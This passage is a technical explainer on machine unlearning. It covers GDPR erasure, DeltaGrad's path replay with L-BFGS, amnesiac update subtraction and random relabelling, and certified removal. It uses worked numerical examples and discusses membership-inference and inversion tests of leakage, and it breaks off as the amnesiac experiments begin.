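# DeltaGrad, amnesiac unlearning and certified data removal: what fast forgetting costs in accuracy and leakage

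## Deletion requests, retraining and the measurement of forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training records no longer influence it. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. Training adjusts a single set of numbers, the model's parameters, in response to every record. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) points out that deleting a record from the database afterwards leaves these parameters unchanged, so the model retains information from the record.

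Operators usually remove a record from a model to protect privacy, though they may also want to remove erroneous records or reduce bias. The obvious method is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. According to Mercuri and colleagues, training a modern deep-learning model can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. In 2020 three research groups published faster substitutes, DeltaGrad, amnesiac unlearning and certified removal, each of which defines forgetting differently.

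### The legal background

Europe's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 lets a person require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. It makes exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

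The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data protection authorities coordinate, counts the right to erasure among the most frequently exercised data protection rights. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations and found that some of the organisations had difficulty deleting personal data even from backups.

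Article 17 concerns personal data and does not mention models. Whether a deletion request applies to a trained model therefore depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The Irish authority put a version of this question to the EDPB, which answered in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board considers that information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that someone may be able to extract it. Authorities cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, whether directly from the model or through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

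An authority that finds a developer processed data unlawfully can order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself. When judging proportionality, it may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. People whose data was processed unlawfully can also request deletion under Article 17. But the board set no technical standard for how thoroughly a model must forget. Mercuri and colleagues had already complained in 2022 that unclear regulation made it hard to argue for one kind of guarantee over another.

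### How training works

Training searches for parameters that make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, write it as an average over the n training records:

F(w) = (1/n) · [F₁(w) + F₂(w) + … + Fₙ(w)]

Here w stands for the parameters and Fᵢ(w) for the loss on record i. The gradient of F is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Gradient descent computes the gradient at the current w, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Computing it over all the records at every step is slow, so most large models use stochastic gradient descent, which draws a small random batch of records each time and steps according to that batch alone:

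new w = old w − η · (average gradient over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and training usually takes many.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. A loss is strongly convex when its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount in every direction. Such a loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches that point from any start. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a strongly convex loss. Deep neural networks do not, and two training runs on the same data can finish with quite different parameters.

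As a small example, let the data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, let the model be a single number w, and let the loss on a record x be the squared error (w − x)². The gradient of the average loss is 2(w − m), where m is the mean of the data, and the Hessian is 2 everywhere, so the loss is strongly convex and is smallest at w = m. Training on all four numbers gives w = 4. If the person behind the number 10 asks for deletion, 10 is the deleted data and 1, 2 and 3 are the retained data. Training on the retained data alone gives w = 2.

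In this case anyone can work out the effect of the 10 by hand, but nobody can do the same for a training record in a neural network. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. There is no efficient way to measure how far one record moved the parameters. Training also involves a lot of randomness, and it is incremental, so every update depends on all the updates before it.

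The last difficulty appears even with the four numbers. Suppose the model trains on them one at a time, starting from w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.25, so that each step halves the distance between w and the current number. In the order 10, 1, 2, 3, w moves to 5, then 3, 2.5 and 2.75. Without the 10, it moves to 0.5, 1.25 and 2.125. The step for the number 1 lowers w by 2 in the first run and raises it by 0.5 in the second, so part of the 10's influence is in updates attributed to other records.

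### The retrained model and continued training

The standard of comparison for any unlearning method is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on only the retained data, with the same settings. Bourtoule and colleagues use it to define unlearning. Models that train on all the data and then unlearn a record must follow the same probability distribution as models that never trained on that record. The definition compares distributions because individual parameters prove little. Two runs on identical data can give different models, and different data can give the same model (the numbers 1, 2 and 3 give w = 2, but so does the number 2 alone). Wu and colleagues note that retraining after the deletion of a few records can take as much computation as the original training, because the operator has to compute the whole training path again.

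In continued training, the operator keeps the existing model and trains it further on the retained data. In the example, with the same learning rate and all three retained numbers (1, 2 and 3) in each batch, continued training starts from 4 and moves to 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Retraining from scratch starts from 0 and moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. With a strongly convex loss, both runs will converge to 2 if they go on long enough. After three steps, though, the continued model is still above 2, and someone who knows the retained numbers and the training procedure can tell that training from 0 would never have produced that value.

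A neural network's loss has no single minimum, so the two runs may not converge to the same model. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, explain that continued training might still work because networks tend to lose old information as they train on new data. But they say there is no guarantee of how long this will take, and in their experiments even a large amount of such training did not stop the leaks. They call this baseline "naive retraining", the name Mercuri and colleagues give to retraining from scratch, so a method that beats the baseline in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* does not necessarily match a retrained model.

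### Accuracy, leakage and time

A fast substitute trades accuracy and leakage against time.

Accuracy means performance on the retained data and on test data, which the operator held back from training. The fair comparison is with the retrained model rather than the original, because genuine deletion can itself reduce accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues say this is likely when the operator deletes a large fraction of the data or records that are especially typical of their kind.

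Leakage is what someone with access to the model can learn about the deleted data. Time saved is usually given as a ratio, so a speed-up of 4 means the method takes a quarter of the time of retraining. The ratio can overstate the savings because it leaves out any extra work or storage the method needed during the original training.

Researchers mostly measure leakage by attacking the model. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Knowing this can matter even if the attacker learns nothing else. Graves and colleagues give the example of a bankruptcy-risk model, where a person's presence in the training data could expose their financial history. A simple version of the attack works because models tend to fit their training records better than other records. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and flags it as a member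 if the loss is below some threshold.

To score such an attack after a deletion, a tester needs the deleted records and a set of similar records that were never in the training data. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the attack flags 80 of the deleted records and 20 of the others. Its recall, the share of members it flags, is 0.8. Its false positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is 0.2. Recall means little on its own, because an attack that flags every record has a recall of 1 but also a false positive rate of 1.

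Moving the threshold changes both recall and the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under this curve summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen deleted record as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because the area is an average, it can hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty and fails on everyone else, so recall at a very low false positive rate is often more informative.

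In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a class or record looks like by holding the model's parameters fixed and changing the input. In the version that Graves and colleagues use, the attacker starts from an almost blank image with a little noise, computes how each pixel should change to make the model more confident in a chosen class, shifts the pixels that way, and repeats. The result is a picture of what the model treats as typical of the class. Recall and false positive rates do not apply to this attack. Graves and colleagues count it as a success if the attacker can glean what the class represents, which is largely a visual judgment.

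### Why the target is not the lowest accuracy on deleted data

The four numbers show why a model that does worse on the deleted data has not necessarily forgotten it better.

| Model | w | Squared error on 10 | Mean squared error on 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36 | 4.67 |
| Retrained | 2 | 64 | 0.67 |
| Pushed further from 10 | 0 | 100 | 4.67 |

The model at w = 0 fits the retained data no better than the original model did, even though it has forgotten best when judged by its error on 10. Full training on 1, 2 and 3 would never produce it. An observer who knows the three retained numbers would expect w to be 2, and could guess from the gap that someone had pushed the model away from a large number.

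The same goes for attack scores. Suppose that after a removal the attack flags 20 of the 100 outside records but only 2 of the 100 deleted ones. The deleted records still leak information despite the low recall, because an attacker can reverse the rule and treat an unusually poor fit as the mark of a deleted record. One of the two methods in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* seems open to this risk, at least in principle. The operator gives the deleted records random wrong labels and trains on them for a few more iterations, and the resulting model may get those records wrong more often than a model that never trained on them.

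A model retrained without the deleted records will often still classify them correctly. If an operator removes one photograph of a dog from a collection with thousands of them, the retrained model will probably still label that photograph correctly. Good accuracy on a deleted record therefore doesn't prove that the deletion failed. Accuracy should fall sharply only when the deletion removes the data the model needed to generalise, such as every photograph of a dog.

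### An exact alternative, and three views of forgetting

SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues, matches the retrained standard exactly with less computation. The operator splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. When a deletion request comes in, the operator needs to retrain only the model whose shard held the record, and can restart from a copy saved before that record entered training.

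How well this works depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and the accuracy of the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to train on. Starting from models already trained on other data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

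As *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains, the guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on the models the operator has published. But people may well ask for deletion because of what a model predicted about them. SISA is still used, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) extends it to removing whole classes.

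DeltaGrad, amnesiac unlearning and certified removal give up exactness, and their inventors disagree about what should replace it. Wu and colleagues consider a method successful if it produces parameters very close to those of the retrained model. Graves and colleagues look instead at what an attacker can recover, and test their models with membership inference and inversion. Passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried, a limit the EDPB also notes.

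Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, argue that a model can be close to a retrained one and still reveal the deleted record. In their example, a regression weight would be exactly zero without a certain record, so even a tiny value left after removal reveals that the record was there. By the same reasoning, w = 2.01 would reveal the 10, since the retained numbers lead to exactly 2. They therefore require a proof that the model after removal is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained one, and they add random noise during training to hide any small error that remains.

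## DeltaGrad, which corrects the stored path of training

The objection that a nearly retrained model can still reveal a deleted record matters when someone is looking for that record, but statisticians and engineers often refit models without certain records for reasons other than privacy. The jackknife, a method for correcting the bias of an estimate, refits a model once for each record, with that record left out, so a dataset of 60,000 records takes 60,000 refits. An engineer may want to see how a model would look without a few suspicious outliers, or how much each record contributes to the result. Wu and colleagues list these uses alongside privacy, and in most of them a tiny error in the parameters would not matter.

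Unlike SISA and certified removal, DeltaGrad does not change how the model is trained. The operator trains a single model by ordinary gradient descent and only has to save a log of the run. DeltaGrad can add training records as well as delete them.

### Replaying the run without the deleted records

At every iteration of the original training, the operator saves the parameters w and the average gradient over all n records, ∇F(w). When r records have to go, DeltaGrad replays the run from the same starting point, which produces a new sequence of parameters v. Retraining from scratch would take this step each time:

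new v = v − η · (sum of the retained records' gradients at v) / (n − r)

The sum is expensive because it covers nearly the whole dataset. DeltaGrad rewrites it as a difference:

sum over retained records = n · ∇F(v) − (sum of the deleted records' gradients at v)

The sum over the deleted records is cheap, since there are few of them. The full-data gradient ∇F(v) is still expensive, and the operator has no saved copy of it because the original run never visited v. At the same iteration, though, the original run was at a nearby point w, where the operator did save the gradient. DeltaGrad starts from that saved value and corrects it for the distance between the two points:

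∇F(v) ≈ ∇F(w) + Q · (v − w)

Here Q is an estimate of the Hessian, so the correction is the rate at which the gradient changes multiplied by how far the parameters have moved. By the mean value theorem, the formula is exact if Q equals the average Hessian along the straight line from w to v, so all the error comes from estimating Q.

For example, an operator trains w on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, using full batches and a learning rate of 0.25. Training moves w from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The operator saves these three values, along with the average gradient at each (−8, −4 and −2). Then the person who supplied the 10 asks for its deletion.

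In the first step both runs are at 0, so the saved average gradient, −8, needs no correction. Multiplying it by four gives the total gradient, −32. Subtracting −20, the gradient of the 10's loss at 0, leaves −12, an average of −4 over the three retained numbers. The replay moves from 0 to 1.

In the second step, the replay is at 1, while the original run was at 2 with a gradient of −4. The replay is lower by 1 and the Hessian is 2, so DeltaGrad adds a correction of −2 and estimates the average gradient at 1 as −6. Multiplying by four gives the total for all four numbers, −24. Subtracting the gradient of the 10's loss at 1, which is −18, leaves −6, an average of −2 over the three retained numbers. The replay then moves from 1 to 1.5.

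Retraining from scratch also goes through 0, 1 and 1.5. The match is exact because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. Without the correction, the second step would have taken the replay down to 0.83, away from the retrained model's final value of 2. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters change, so even a good estimate of it leaves some error.

### Estimating the curvature with L-BFGS

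The example assumed the Hessian was known. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian is a p × p table of numbers. Logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 7,850 parameters, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries. DeltaGrad avoids computing this table by using L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), an established optimization method that estimates curvature from a few past observations.

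At some iterations DeltaGrad computes the full gradient at v exactly. It can then compare the two runs at that iteration and store two differences:

Δw = v − w

Δg = ∇F(v) − ∇F(w)

With a single parameter, dividing Δg by Δw gives the curvature. In the example, the exact gradients at 1 and 2 are −6 and −4, so Δg is −2, Δw is −1 and the curvature is 2. With thousands of parameters, one such pair reveals the curvature in one direction only. L-BFGS therefore begins by assuming the same curvature in every direction, taken from one of the stored pairs, and then revises Q with each pair in turn:

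new Q = Q − (Q Δw Δwᵀ Q) / (Δwᵀ Q Δw) + (Δg Δgᵀ) / (Δgᵀ Δw)

The first fraction removes the old estimate of curvature along Δw, and the second adds the observed value, so multiplying the new Q by Δw gives exactly Δg. DeltaGrad computes the product Q · (v − w) directly from the stored vectors without writing out Q, so the amount of computation grows with p rather than p². Wu and colleagues keep only the two most recent pairs.

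Most uses of L-BFGS compare successive points of one run, but DeltaGrad compares the original run with the replay at the same iteration. This suits DeltaGrad because its estimate has to be accurate in the direction that separates the two runs.

Errors would build up if DeltaGrad estimated the gradient at every step, so it computes exact gradients for the first j₀ iterations, called the burn-in, and at every T₀-th iteration afterwards. These exact steps also supply fresh pairs for L-BFGS. If the burn-in is short and the estimated steps take almost no computation, the replay needs about 1/T₀ of the work of retraining, so a T₀ of 5 would ideally make it five times as fast as retraining.

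### What Wu and colleagues proved

The first theorem covers full-batch gradient descent. It assumes that the deleted share r/n is small and that every record's loss is strongly convex, with curvature that is also bounded from above. The gradients must be bounded, and the Hessian must change smoothly. Finally, the stored differences Δw must point in sufficiently different directions, because otherwise L-BFGS would keep observing the same curvature. Under these assumptions, after enough iterations:

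distance between DeltaGrad's parameters and the retrained ones = o(r/n)

The notation o(r/n) means that the distance becomes negligible compared with r/n as r/n shrinks. Wu and colleagues show that the original parameters, left uncorrected, are at most (2c/μ) · (r/n) away from the retrained ones, where c is the largest gradient of any record and μ is the smallest curvature. In the example the actual distance is 2, which is the deleted share, 1/4, times the difference between the deleted number and the mean of the others, 10 − 2. DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than r/n, and the long-run bound in the appendix falls roughly with the square of r/n, so deleting half as many records cuts that bound to about a quarter.

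The theorem shows that DeltaGrad gets closer to the retrained parameters than the unmodified model does. Wu and colleagues' conclusion calls the method "provably more accurate than the baseline of retraining from scratch", but the theorem cannot show that because it measures error as distance from the retrained parameters.

For stochastic gradient descent, the replay uses the same random batches as the original run, minus the deleted records. With batches of B records, the bound becomes:

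distance = o(r/n + B^(−1/4))

The extra term is there because a batch is only a sample, so it may contain more than its share of the deleted records, and its curvature may differ from that of the full dataset. The term shrinks very slowly as batches grow. For a batch of 10,200 records, which Wu and colleagues used on most of their datasets, B^(−1/4) is about 0.1, ten times the largest deletion rate in their main experiments. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a batch of 100 million records. At a fixed batch size, the term doesn't shrink when the operator deletes fewer records, so the theorem no longer guarantees that smaller deletions leave negligible errors.

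The theorem may give no guarantee when batches are small. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that it holds, which depends on the batch size, the number of parameters and the number of iterations. For 7,850 parameters and batches of 32, this bound is already below zero after three iterations. Practitioners often train neural networks with batches of tens or hundreds of records. Wu and colleagues leave smaller batches to future work.

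### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments use logistic regression on four datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Covtype has 581,012 records of forest land in seven classes, HIGGS has 11 million simulated physics events in two classes, and RCV1 has 20,242 training documents. Wu and colleagues deleted up to 1% of the records at random, updated the model both by DeltaGrad and by retraining, and repeated each test ten times.

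DeltaGrad was up to 1.6 times as fast as retraining on HIGGS, 2 times on covtype, 2.6 times on MNIST and 6.5 times on RCV1. The Euclidean distance between its parameters and the retrained ones was less than 0.0001. Test accuracy was almost identical, and the largest difference after a deletion was 0.008 percentage points, on MNIST with 1% of the records removed.

In a second experiment they deleted 100 random records one after another and updated the model each time.

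| Dataset | Period T₀ | Speed-up | Distance from retrained model if nothing is done | Distance after DeltaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.00014 |
| Covtype | 5 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| HIGGS | 3 | 1.8 | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 |
| RCV1 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 |

On MNIST, DeltaGrad removed about 97% of the gap between the original and the retrained parameters. But making 100 deletions in sequence left a larger error than deleting 600 records (1% of the data) at once. This suggests that errors accumulate when each update starts from the approximate results of the previous one.

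All the speed-ups are well below T₀. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the hardware. L-BFGS involves many small matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do not speed up much, and fixed overheads such as copying data to the processor take up a larger share of the time when each step involves little computation. The tests were also small. In a sample run on DeltaGrad's code page, retraining took 4.6 seconds and DeltaGrad took 1.6. These experiments do not reach the scale at which retraining takes days or weeks and a substitute is most needed.

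The distances are good evidence that DeltaGrad works as intended, at least for convex models and large batches. The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence, because deleting 1% of the records at random barely changes test accuracy. When Wu and colleagues retrained from scratch, deleting 1% of the data instead of 0.005% changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and less than 0.04 on the other three datasets. An operator who ignored the deletion request would probably have matched the retrained model's accuracy about as well as DeltaGrad did. Agreement on HIGGS is even weaker evidence, because the models there were right only about 53% of the time after deletions, little better than chance.

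The appendix contains a test with larger deletions. With 20% of MNIST removed, DeltaGrad's distance from the retrained parameters was on the order of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the original model, and accuracy was still within 0.002 points. Retraining took 2.27 seconds and DeltaGrad took 1.53, a speed-up of about 1.5, though Wu and colleagues report 1.67. In another test, they added random outliers to RCV1, up to 10% of the data, and then removed them. DeltaGrad was at least 2.18 times as fast as retraining.

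In another set of tests, Wu and colleagues varied the settings while deleting a single MNIST record. Raising T₀ from 5 to 10 or 20 saved little time, and at those values larger batches no longer brought the result closer to the retrained model. A longer burn-in took more time without improving the result much. For logistic regression, they recommend a T₀ of 5 and a burn-in of 5 to 20 iterations.

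The DeltaGrad experiments did not include a membership inference attack or any other attack. They measure how far the parameters are from the retrained ones, but they don't show what an observer could learn from the remaining difference.

### Neural networks

The theorems do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex. Wu and colleagues wrote a variant for such models that adds two checks. Whenever it computes an exact gradient, it checks whether Δg and Δw point in broadly the same direction, as they must on a bowl-shaped loss, and discards the pair if they don't. At the other iterations, it computes the gradient exactly if the estimated change in the gradient is at least as large as the change in the parameters, because the estimate could then be far off. Mercuri and colleagues note that this variant makes unlearning take more computation.

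The test network had one hidden layer of 300 units and learned to classify MNIST digits. DeltaGrad computed exact gradients during burn-in, which took up a quarter of all iterations, and at every second iteration after that. At least 62.5% of the iterations therefore used exact gradients, so the speed-up could not have exceeded 1.6 times. The measured speed-up was about 1.4 times, with accuracy within 0.003 points of retraining. Training used the full dataset at every step, so the experiment did not test a network trained with stochastic batches.

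For networks of this kind, Wu and colleagues recommend a burn-in of up to half the iterations and a T₀ of 2 or 1. With a T₀ of 1, DeltaGrad computes every gradient exactly, so it is equivalent to retraining.

DeltaGrad worked better on a large network with every layer frozen except the last. The network was ResNet152, an image-recognition model that had already learned from other data, and its last layer was trained on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. This amounts to logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers produce, so the loss is convex again. DeltaGrad was up to 3 times as fast as retraining, and its parameters were at most 0.004 from the retrained ones, compared with up to 0.02 for the original model. Many practitioners reuse pre-trained networks in this way, but DeltaGrad corrects only the last layer, so it doesn't help if the deleted records were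 also used to train the frozen ones.

DeltaGrad approximates one retraining run, which has the same starting point and batches as the original. This choice of comparison matters more for networks than for convex models, because a network's retraining runs can end in different places. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition requires the updated model to be typical of retrained models, and closeness to a single run does not show that it is.

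### The cost of keeping the path

DeltaGrad needs the parameters and the gradient from every iteration. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its first layer has 784 × 300 + 300 = 235,500 parameters and its second has 300 × 10 + 10 = 3,010, for a total of 238,510. The gradient has one number per parameter, so each iteration adds 477,020 numbers to storage. At 4 bytes each, that is about 1.9 MB per iteration, twice the size of the model.

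The total storage grows with the number of iterations, so smaller batches require more space. Training on MNIST for 20 epochs with batches of 16,384 requires 80 iterations, and the saved path fills about 150 MB. With batches of 32, the same 20 epochs require 37,500 iterations, and the path fills about 72 GB. A model with a billion parameters would need 8 GB for each iteration.

Wu and colleagues compare DeltaGrad's memory use only with that of PrIU, their earlier method for linear and logistic regression. On MNIST, DeltaGrad used 2.7 GB and PrIU used 27 to 29 GB, but PrIU's memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters.

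The saved path is also a privacy risk, because the operator computed it from the deleted data. In the four-number example, the first saved gradient is −8 at w = 0. Anyone who sees it can work out that the mean of the data was 4, and anyone who also knows the other three numbers can work out that the fourth was 10. An operator who updates the model but keeps the old path has not erased the record's influence from their systems. DeltaGrad's version for successive deletions overwrites the path with the corrected values after each deletion. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, who tested DeltaGrad against rival methods in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021), also update the stored path after every deletion, because the next deletion starts from it. The operator must keep the deleted records until the replay is finished, because every step uses their gradients.

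### Hiding the remaining error with noise

Wu and colleagues argue that the GDPR requires more than differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single record can change the probabilities of the possible training results, because a differentially private model may still contain some contribution from a deleted record. DeltaGrad also leaves a small contribution from the record whenever its curvature estimates are inexact. For privacy-related deletion, they therefore offer an optional step that adds random noise to the finished parameters.

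This step is meant to achieve ε-approximate deletion. For any set of possible models, the probability that DeltaGrad with noise produces a model in that set and the probability that retraining with noise does must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. With an ε of 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by up to about 10%, so someone who sees only the final model has little basis for telling which procedure produced it.

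The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The operator adds an independent draw to each parameter, with this scale:

scale = √p · (upper bound on the distance to the retrained parameters) / ε

Shifting a Laplace distribution by some amount changes the logarithm of its density by at most that amount divided by the scale. The shifts over all p parameters add up to at most √p times the straight-line distance. With the scale above, the total change in the logarithm is at most ε, as the definition requires.

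The upper bound on the distance from the retrained model comes from the convergence proof. It grows roughly with the square of the deleted share and also depends on the learning rate, the smallest curvature, the largest gradient and how quickly the Hessian changes. An operator would have to work out these constants for their own model. Measuring the distance directly would require the retraining that DeltaGrad is meant to avoid. The bound assumes strong convexity, so it doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks.

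By a rough calculation, the noise could be large enough to harm accuracy. If the proven bound were as small as 0.00014, the distance measured after 100 deletions on MNIST, then with 7,850 parameters and an ε of 1, the noise scale would be about 0.012 per parameter. The noise would typically move the whole set of parameters by about 1.6, more than 300 times the distance of 0.005 between the original and retrained models. Wu and colleagues did not test how the noise affects accuracy.

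### Corrections and later variants

The code page lists no correction to the algorithm or its proof. However, the paper's main text mistakenly omits the saved gradient from the update formula for stochastic batches, which could mislead someone implementing the algorithm. The appendix gives the full formula.

In *CHEF*, Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2021) adapted DeltaGrad to correct labels. Changing a record's label amounts to deleting the old record and adding a new one, and DeltaGrad can do both at once. Their variant, DeltaGrad-L, updated models up to 7.5 times as fast as retraining. They still assume a strongly convex loss and few changed records, and they describe DeltaGrad's approximation errors as "not negligible", so the exact steps remain necessary.

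The replay idea has spread furthest in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send a central server their updates rather than their data. In *FedRecover* (2022), the server saves the shared model and each device's update in every round. If it later finds that some devices were malicious, it replays the training without them and uses L-BFGS to estimate what the remaining devices would have sent. This spares the devices most of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024) adapts the estimate so that two servers do this work. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) uses it in a system that asks the devices for exact updates when necessary.

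*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) also works with the training path but drops L-BFGS. It approximates how much each record shifted the path of stochastic gradient descent, using exact products of the Hessian with a vector. An extra backward pass through the network gives such a product without building the Hessian. The method also never inverts the Hessian, so it does not need a convex loss to make inversion possible.

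Researchers still use DeltaGrad as a baseline, most recently in *Learning to Unlearn* (2026). *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios* (2024), which focuses on large deletions, describes DeltaGrad as state of the art for deleting a relatively small share of the data.

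## Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts stored updates

Graves and colleagues wanted to delete records from deep networks, which DeltaGrad's proofs do not cover. They expected certified removal to fail there too, because deep networks are harder to analyse than the linear models on which Guo and colleagues tested it. Researchers have since proved some guarantees for deep networks, but in 2020 an operator who did not want to split the training data into shards, as SISA requires, had little to rely on.

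Graves and colleagues tested models by attacking them. They argue that if an attacker can still learn something private from a model about a person who asked for deletion, the operator has not protected that person and may be liable under the GDPR. Membership inference and inversion attacks test for this harm directly, and an operator can try them on many kinds of network without knowing constants such as the smallest curvature of the loss. The attacks also don't require comparing parameters, which can differ widely between retrained networks.

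Graves and colleagues assume a fairly strong attacker, who has all the parameters of the current model and a supply of similar data, but no earlier version of the model. Hiding the parameters would not be enough, they say, because attackers can copy a model by querying it and then attack the copy. They also accept that attacks show only whether a model tends to leak, not how much information it has kept, and they knew of no method that could measure how much it has kept.

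### Logging and subtracting the updates

Each batch in training moves the parameters by some amount, called an update, and the trained parameters are the starting parameters plus all the updates. In amnesiac unlearning, the operator logs which records were in which batch and stores the update from each batch. When someone asks for deletion, the operator finds every batch that contained the record and subtracts its update:

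w after unlearning = w − (sum of the stored updates from batches that contained deleted data)

The sum covers all epochs. In a run of 10 epochs, each record appears in 10 batches, so deleting one record takes 10 subtractions and no new gradients, whereas DeltaGrad has to replay the entire run. If the deletion affects many batches, the operator then fine-tunes the model briefly on the retained data.

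Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that deleting two sets of records in turn gives the same parameters as deleting them together, and that the operator can discard the subtracted updates afterwards. Both points hold when the operator only subtracts. An operator who also fine-tunes the model has to log the fine-tuning updates too, because a later deletion request may concern a record that contributed to them.

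The log has to exist before the first request arrives. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) note in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* that operators therefore cannot use the method on a model they trained without one.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the stored updates does not produce the same model as retraining without the deleted record, because the later updates would also have been different without it.

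Suppose the operator trains on the batch {3, 10} and then on {1, 2}, starting from w = 0. The learning rate is again 0.25, so each step moves w halfway to the mean of the batch. The first batch has a mean of 6.5 and moves w to 3.25. The second has a mean of 1.5 and moves w to 2.375. The operator stores the updates +3.25 and −0.875.

When the person who contributed the 10 asks for deletion, the operator subtracts 3.25, which leaves −0.875. Retraining on {3} and then {1, 2} gives 1.5. The unlearned model is 2.375 away from the retrained one, while the original model was 0.875 away.

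Most of this gap comes from the update for {1, 2}, which was negative because the 10 had already pushed w up to 3.25. Starting from 0, the same batch would have raised w by 0.75 instead of lowering it by 0.875, a difference of 1.625. The other 0.75 of the gap is the contribution of the 3, which the operator lost by undoing the batch that contained both the 3 and the 10.

The deleted number can also still be recovered from the result. Anyone who knows the retained numbers and the training procedure can compute it as 3 − 8w, which gives 10 when w is −0.875. If the deleted number had been 20, training would have ended at 3.625, subtraction would have left −2.125, and the same formula would give 20. In the original model, a deleted number x added x/8 to w. After subtraction it lowers w by x/8, so its influence is the same size but has the opposite sign.

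An attacker who has both versions of the model can also compare them to recover the exact update that the operator subtracted. The difference between 2.375 and −0.875 is 3.25, which is half the mean of 3 and 10.

In general, an update Δ changes the one after it by about this much:

change in the next update ≈ −η · Hessian · Δ

In the example this is −0.25 × 2 × 3.25 = −1.625, as above. Unlike DeltaGrad, amnesiac unlearning does not correct for this kind of change. The error is small if the learning rate is low and few updates follow, but it can build up over a long run. If training on the same two batches lasts three epochs, w ends at 3.12, subtraction leaves it at −3.96, and retraining gives 1.97.

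Fine-tuning on the three retained numbers would repair the model, moving w from −0.875 to 0.56, then 1.28, and eventually to 2. But continued training from the original 2.375 would reach 2 sooner, so here the subtraction only adds work. The example is harsher than a typical network because one deleted record affects half of the batches. With 50,000 records in batches of 64, one record affects about one batch in 800.

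### Relabelling the deleted data at random

Graves and colleagues also describe a method that needs no log, which they call "unlearning". To delete a whole class, the operator gives each of its records a random wrong label and trains the existing model for a few more iterations on the altered dataset. To delete individual records, the operator replaces each one with a small number of copies that have random wrong labels. This is meant to corrupt what the model has learned about the data until nothing useful remains.

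The operator must keep the deleted data until this training finishes. Graves and colleagues consider that acceptable because the GDPR allows up to a month for erasure. They recommend relabelling for large deletions and subtraction for small ones.

The names can cause confusion. Foster and colleagues call relabelling "amnesiac" in their benchmark, so their results under that name do not concern subtraction.

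### The 2020 experiments

Graves and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and compared them with continued training. They used MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

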